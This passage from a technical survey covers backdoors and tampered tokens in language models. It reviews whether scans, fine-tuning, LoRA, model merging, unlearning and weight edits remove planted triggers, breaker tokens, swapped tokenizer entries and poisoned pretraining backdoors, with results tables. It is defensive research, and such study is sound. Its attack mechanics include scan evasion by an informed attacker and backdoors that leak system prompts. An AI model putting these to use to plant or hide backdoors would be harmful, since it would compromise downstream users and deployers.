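*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) challenges the sceptical argument most directly. Its method examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model or assuming that it has a backdoor, and it can rank one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. But when the researchers acted as an attacker who knew which weights the method reads, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

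Several methods can find crude backdoors without knowing the attacker's objective, so the claim that detection is impossible without that knowledge is too strong. But none of these methods can show that a model is clean, and an attacker who knows how a scan works has a good chance of defeating it.

The disagreement matters less for token-level tampering, because a defender can list many of the likely objectives in advance. Two of them, early stopping and endless output, affect answer length, which is easy to measure. A deployer could put each token in the vocabulary before the same short question and look for answers of unusual length. If a reasoning model normally needed 700 tokens to answer, testing a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would produce about 105 million tokens of output. At the DeepSeek R1 price given earlier, that would cost about $210.

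A few harmless tokens would also lead to long answers, so the deployer would have to retest those with other questions. This calculation is not a tested defence, and the scan would miss any trigger that needs two or more tokens together. But the scan should find a single-token trigger like Deadlock's, even without a trusted original to compare the model with.

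## Whether fine-tuning, merging or replacement removes the tampering

The right repair for a tampered token depends on what the attacker altered. Further training does not change the tokenizer file. It may suppress a planted vector on some kinds of prompt but leave it almost as strong on others, and it may weaken a trained trigger without removing it. Replacing the altered part is usually more reliable if a trusted copy exists.

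### Tokenizer and settings files

Divyanshu points out that fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so models derived from a tampered release inherit its tokenizer. The post includes no experiment on this, but the claim follows because training changes only the weights.

Fine-tuning can hide the fault, however. Suppose somebody has swapped the tokenizer's entries for the plus and minus signs, and a developer fine-tunes the model on correct sums. The tokenizer converts "2 + 2 = 4" to the IDs for "2 − 2 = 4", so the model gradually learns that the minus ID means addition. Its answers improve, but restoring the original tokenizer would now make them worse. The developer should restore the original tokenizer, return to the weights from before the fine-tuning, and train again.

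If nobody has trained the model with the tampered file, restoring the original undoes the change completely. The developer has to replace every copy, including those stored on servers. Settings can be fixed the same way. For example, adding the missing stop ID repaired the official release of Llama 3 8B Instruct without any training.

### Fine-tuning a breaker token

Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a breaker token, which becomes active after a tokenizer transplant. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected matrices. A LoRA correction of rank 16 trains only 32,000 numbers for a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which has a million entries. A higher rank allows a more complex correction.

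They trained separate copies of two attacked base models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, both with tokens from Ministral-3B. Each copy was trained on 5,000 examples from Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming instructions) or GSM8K (school mathematics). Before this training, the breaker token appeared in at least 98% of answers on each of the three prompt sets they had measured. The table gives the token's SER after training at rank 16.

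| Test prompts | Qwen2, trained on Alpaca | Qwen2, CodeAlpaca | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen3, trained on Alpaca | Qwen3, CodeAlpaca | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3% | 6% | 64% | 3% | 3% | 80% |
| Medical flashcards | 2% | 7% | 79% | 9% | 16% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 70% | 55% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| SQuAD v2 (reading questions) | 69% | 59% | 62% | 7% | 13% | 76% |
| HumanEval (unfinished programs) | 88% | 48% | 60% | 34% | 6% | 65% |
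| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 24% | 18% | 35% | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 44% | 68% | 85% | 8% | 20% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 84% | 82% | 85% | 14% | 36% | 88% |
| XSum (news articles) | 95% | 98% | 99% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| WikiText (encyclopedia text) | 99% | 96% | 96% | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that LoRA suppresses the token mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The Qwen2 results fit this well, since training on Alpaca almost removed the token from answers to Alpaca prompts but made practically no difference on WikiText. The Qwen3 results are more encouraging, because training on Alpaca reduced the SER to 14% or less on seven of the nine prompt sets.

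The format of the prompt may matter more than its subject. After training on CodeAlpaca's programming instructions, the Qwen2 model emitted the token in 6% of its answers to general instructions but in 48% of its answers to HumanEval's programming tasks. CodeAlpaca, like Alpaca, pairs instructions with answers, while HumanEval asks the model to complete an unfinished function.

The LoRA corrections did not cover the embedding or output tables, so the planted row was unchanged after training. Training could lower the token's score only by changing the hidden states that the model multiplies by that row. The model evidently learned to do this for text like the training examples, but much less for other text.

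Training at higher ranks weakened the tampering but did not remove it. The researchers repeated the Alpaca training on the Qwen2 model at ranks from 8 to 64. From the lowest rank to the highest, the SER fell from 73% to 22% on reading questions and from 79% to 15% on unfinished programs, but only from 99% to 88% on WikiText. Liu and colleagues write that it also stayed above 80% on TruthfulQA, but in their own figures it fell to 51%.

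Training the output table as well would change the planted row directly. Whenever the correct next token is a different one, a basic training step changes the row as follows:

new row = old row − learning rate × token's probability × hidden state

The altered EOS row from the toy vocabulary, (2.5, −1), gives EOS a 64.4% probability when the hidden state is (2, 1). If the correct token is the full stop and the learning rate is 0.5, one training step changes the row to about (1.86, −1.32) and lowers its score in that state from 4 to 2.4. With a hidden state of (1, −2), however, the score is 4.5 both before and after the step. Even direct training can therefore leave a row's effect intact in contexts that the training data did not cover.

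The problem should be smaller for a breaker token, because its row points towards the base model's average hidden state. Corrections learned on one kind of text should therefore carry over to other kinds better than in the toy example. No one appears to have tested this.

### Why a repair needs unfamiliar test prompts

A developer who trained and then tested the Qwen2 model on GSM8K would find an SER of 0% and probably conclude that the repair had worked. But the SER averaged 74% on the other nine prompt sets. A larger GSM8K test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the error comes from the choice of prompts.

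Developers often make this mistake without noticing, because they usually test on a held-out part of the training collection. To check a repair, they should also test on prompts that differ from the training data in subject, length and format, and keep all prompts of those kinds out of training. Tests on encyclopedia text and other non-chat text are relevant even to a chatbot, because users often ask chatbots to summarise news articles, and the SER on the news articles in XSum was at least 95% after all three repairs.

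Because SER depends on answer length, shorter answers can also make a repair look better than it is. If fine-tuning only taught the model to stop after 60 tokens instead of 256, an SER of 98% would fall to about 60% even though the token's probability at each step hadn't changed. The comparison should include answer lengths or, better, the token's probability at each step on the same text.

### Merging with a clean model

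Merging the attacked model with a clean one, for example by averaging their weights, would partly undo the tampering on an existing token's row. In the toy example, averaging the altered EOS row, (2.5, −1), with the original, (0.5, −1), gives (1.5, −1). With the original hidden state, this lowers the EOS probability from 64% to about 20%, still far above the original 3%.

A breaker token is new to the base model, so the clean model has no row to average with the planted one. Liu and colleagues used three common methods to merge two attacked models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, with clean relatives. The merging program therefore copied the planted row unchanged, and the SER after merging was between 99.6% and 100% on all three prompt sets.

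Merging also changed the layers that produce the hidden states, so copying the row did not guarantee this result. The planted row still scored highly, probably because closely related models have similar average hidden states. This persistence makes merging useless as a repair here, though an owner might welcome it in an ownership mark.

Merging can dilute a backdoor that training has spread over many shared weights. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested a backdoor designed for merged models, giving each model in the merge an equal weight:

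| Models merged | Weight of the tampered model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91.67% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 16.67% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.17% |
| 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% |

These rates are all multiples of 1/24, so each may be based on only 24 prompts. In that case, a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. *BadJudge* (2025) cites earlier work in which a weight of 50% was low enough to dilute a backdoor, so the number of clean models needed evidently depends on the attack. Merging in five other models would also change much of the original model's behavior.

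### Removing a trained backdoor

Further training on clean data sometimes removes a trained backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), this training reduced the success rate of simple triggers in a sentiment classifier to 0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% on Llama-3.2-1B. Triggers optimised to survive further training remained effective.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data seems to remove tampering less well. *MetaBackdoor* fine-tuned a tampered model to classify news, and the model still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough to trigger the backdoor. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

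Backdoors planted in pretraining can survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, as the earlier gibberish experiment showed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models that write computer commands after poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. It compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the more effective one, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes that persistence depends on the attacker's goal. False beliefs and prompt theft also measurably survived later training in the gibberish study, but compliance with harmful requests did not persist as strongly.

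Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five repairs on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They planted three behaviours (an insult, a refusal and a secret key inserted into code), each with two types of trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate across the six backdoors.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
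| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with the trigger and normal answers | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and then fine-tunes | No | 38% | 28% |
| CROW, which trains consecutive layers to behave more alike | No | 5% | 63% |
| NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between backdoors. For fine-tuning on clean examples, the standard deviation was over 40 percentage points, so it worked well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others. After most of the repairs, the planted refusal still worked almost every time. CROW did well on Gemma 3, but the model lost about 15% of its benchmark performance and gave harmful answers 20 percentage points more often.

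NEEDLE starts by running the model with and without the trigger and subtracting the average internal activations. The difference gives a direction, written as a vector *b* of length 1, that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit removes that direction from a weight matrix *W*:

new *W* = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

If the backdoor's direction *b* is (1, 0), a layer that would have produced (3, 4) now produces (0, 4). However, *b* overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing *b* alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The full method also preserves four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. The method was least effective against the planted refusal, which still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time.

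*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports on removing backdoors when the trigger is known, in models that fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Further training guided by the trigger cut average attack success from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in ordinary quality.

When the trigger is unknown, a defender can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, which may also remove the original backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains that this might work because two backdoors for the same task can cause very similar internal changes even if their triggers differ.

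*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B that tested whether a second backdoor can be used to remove the first. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original kept working fully or partly, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action. In 40 runs, the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger or refuse its action, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of them. A probe of one repaired model still found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, although its answers were normal.

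Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor does not always remove others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. But removing other types of backdoor had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence. The same amount of training on clean text alone left all the backdoors intact. A planted insult or refusal is also a fixed sentence, so success with this method on one kind of backdoor is weak evidence that it will work on another.

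### Direct remedies for a single token

Most of the direct remedies follow from how tokens work and have not had a published test on breaker tokens.

| Remedy | Suitable for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Restore trusted tokenizer and settings files | Changed strings, stop lists and templates | The mechanism, and the repair of Llama 3's stop list |
| Copy the row from the official release | An altered row of an existing token | The mechanism |
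| Delete or recompute the row | An added token | The mechanism, and a related method for input triggers |
| Block the token at output | An unwanted emitted token | The mechanism |
| Discard the donor and repeat the transplant | A breaker token | Recommended by Liu and colleagues without a reported test |

Deleting an added token removes it from the model's possible outputs. Filling its row with zeros instead is less safe, because the token then always scores 0, which is the highest score whenever all the others are negative. In the toy vocabulary, a hidden state of (−2, −1) gives the other three tokens scores of −3, −2 and −1, so the zeroed token would have a 64% probability.

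Recomputing the row helps only if the new vector does not depend on the suspect donor's vector. Otherwise, the same transplant program would produce the same harmful row. To avoid this, a developer could average the base model's own rows for the pieces of the token's string.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) is the closest published method. It replaces the embeddings of suspected trigger tokens with the vector of the padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. According to the paper, simply replacing a vector also removes useful information about the word. That loss matters less for a planted token that nobody needs.

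Blocking a token at output sets its probability to zero, or very close to it, before the software picks the next token. The other tokens then have the same probabilities as if the blocked token's row did not exist. Blocking is quick and easy to reverse, but it protects only the servers where the operator has set it up, not other people who download the model. It is the wrong repair for an EOS token that appears too early, because answers could no longer end normally. It also does nothing about an input trigger such as Deadlock's, which requires a prompt filter or a repaired embedding row.

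Deleting or blocking one token may not be enough. Liu and colleagues put five breaker tokens in a single donor, each aimed at a different base model. After a transplant into any of the five base models, at least one of the planted tokens appeared in every answer on at least one prompt set. A developer who removes the most obvious token needs to repeat the audit, because another may appear instead.

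That is a good reason to follow their advice to discard the donor and start again with a trusted one. They also suggest changing the transplant method, but this is riskier with the same suspect donor, because they built breaker tokens for four methods. Switching to another base model is no safer, since a token designed for Gemma-2-2B also appeared in up to 76% of answers from Ministral-3B. Repeating the transplant means redoing any later fine-tuning or merging, so auditing the model before that work begins takes much less effort.
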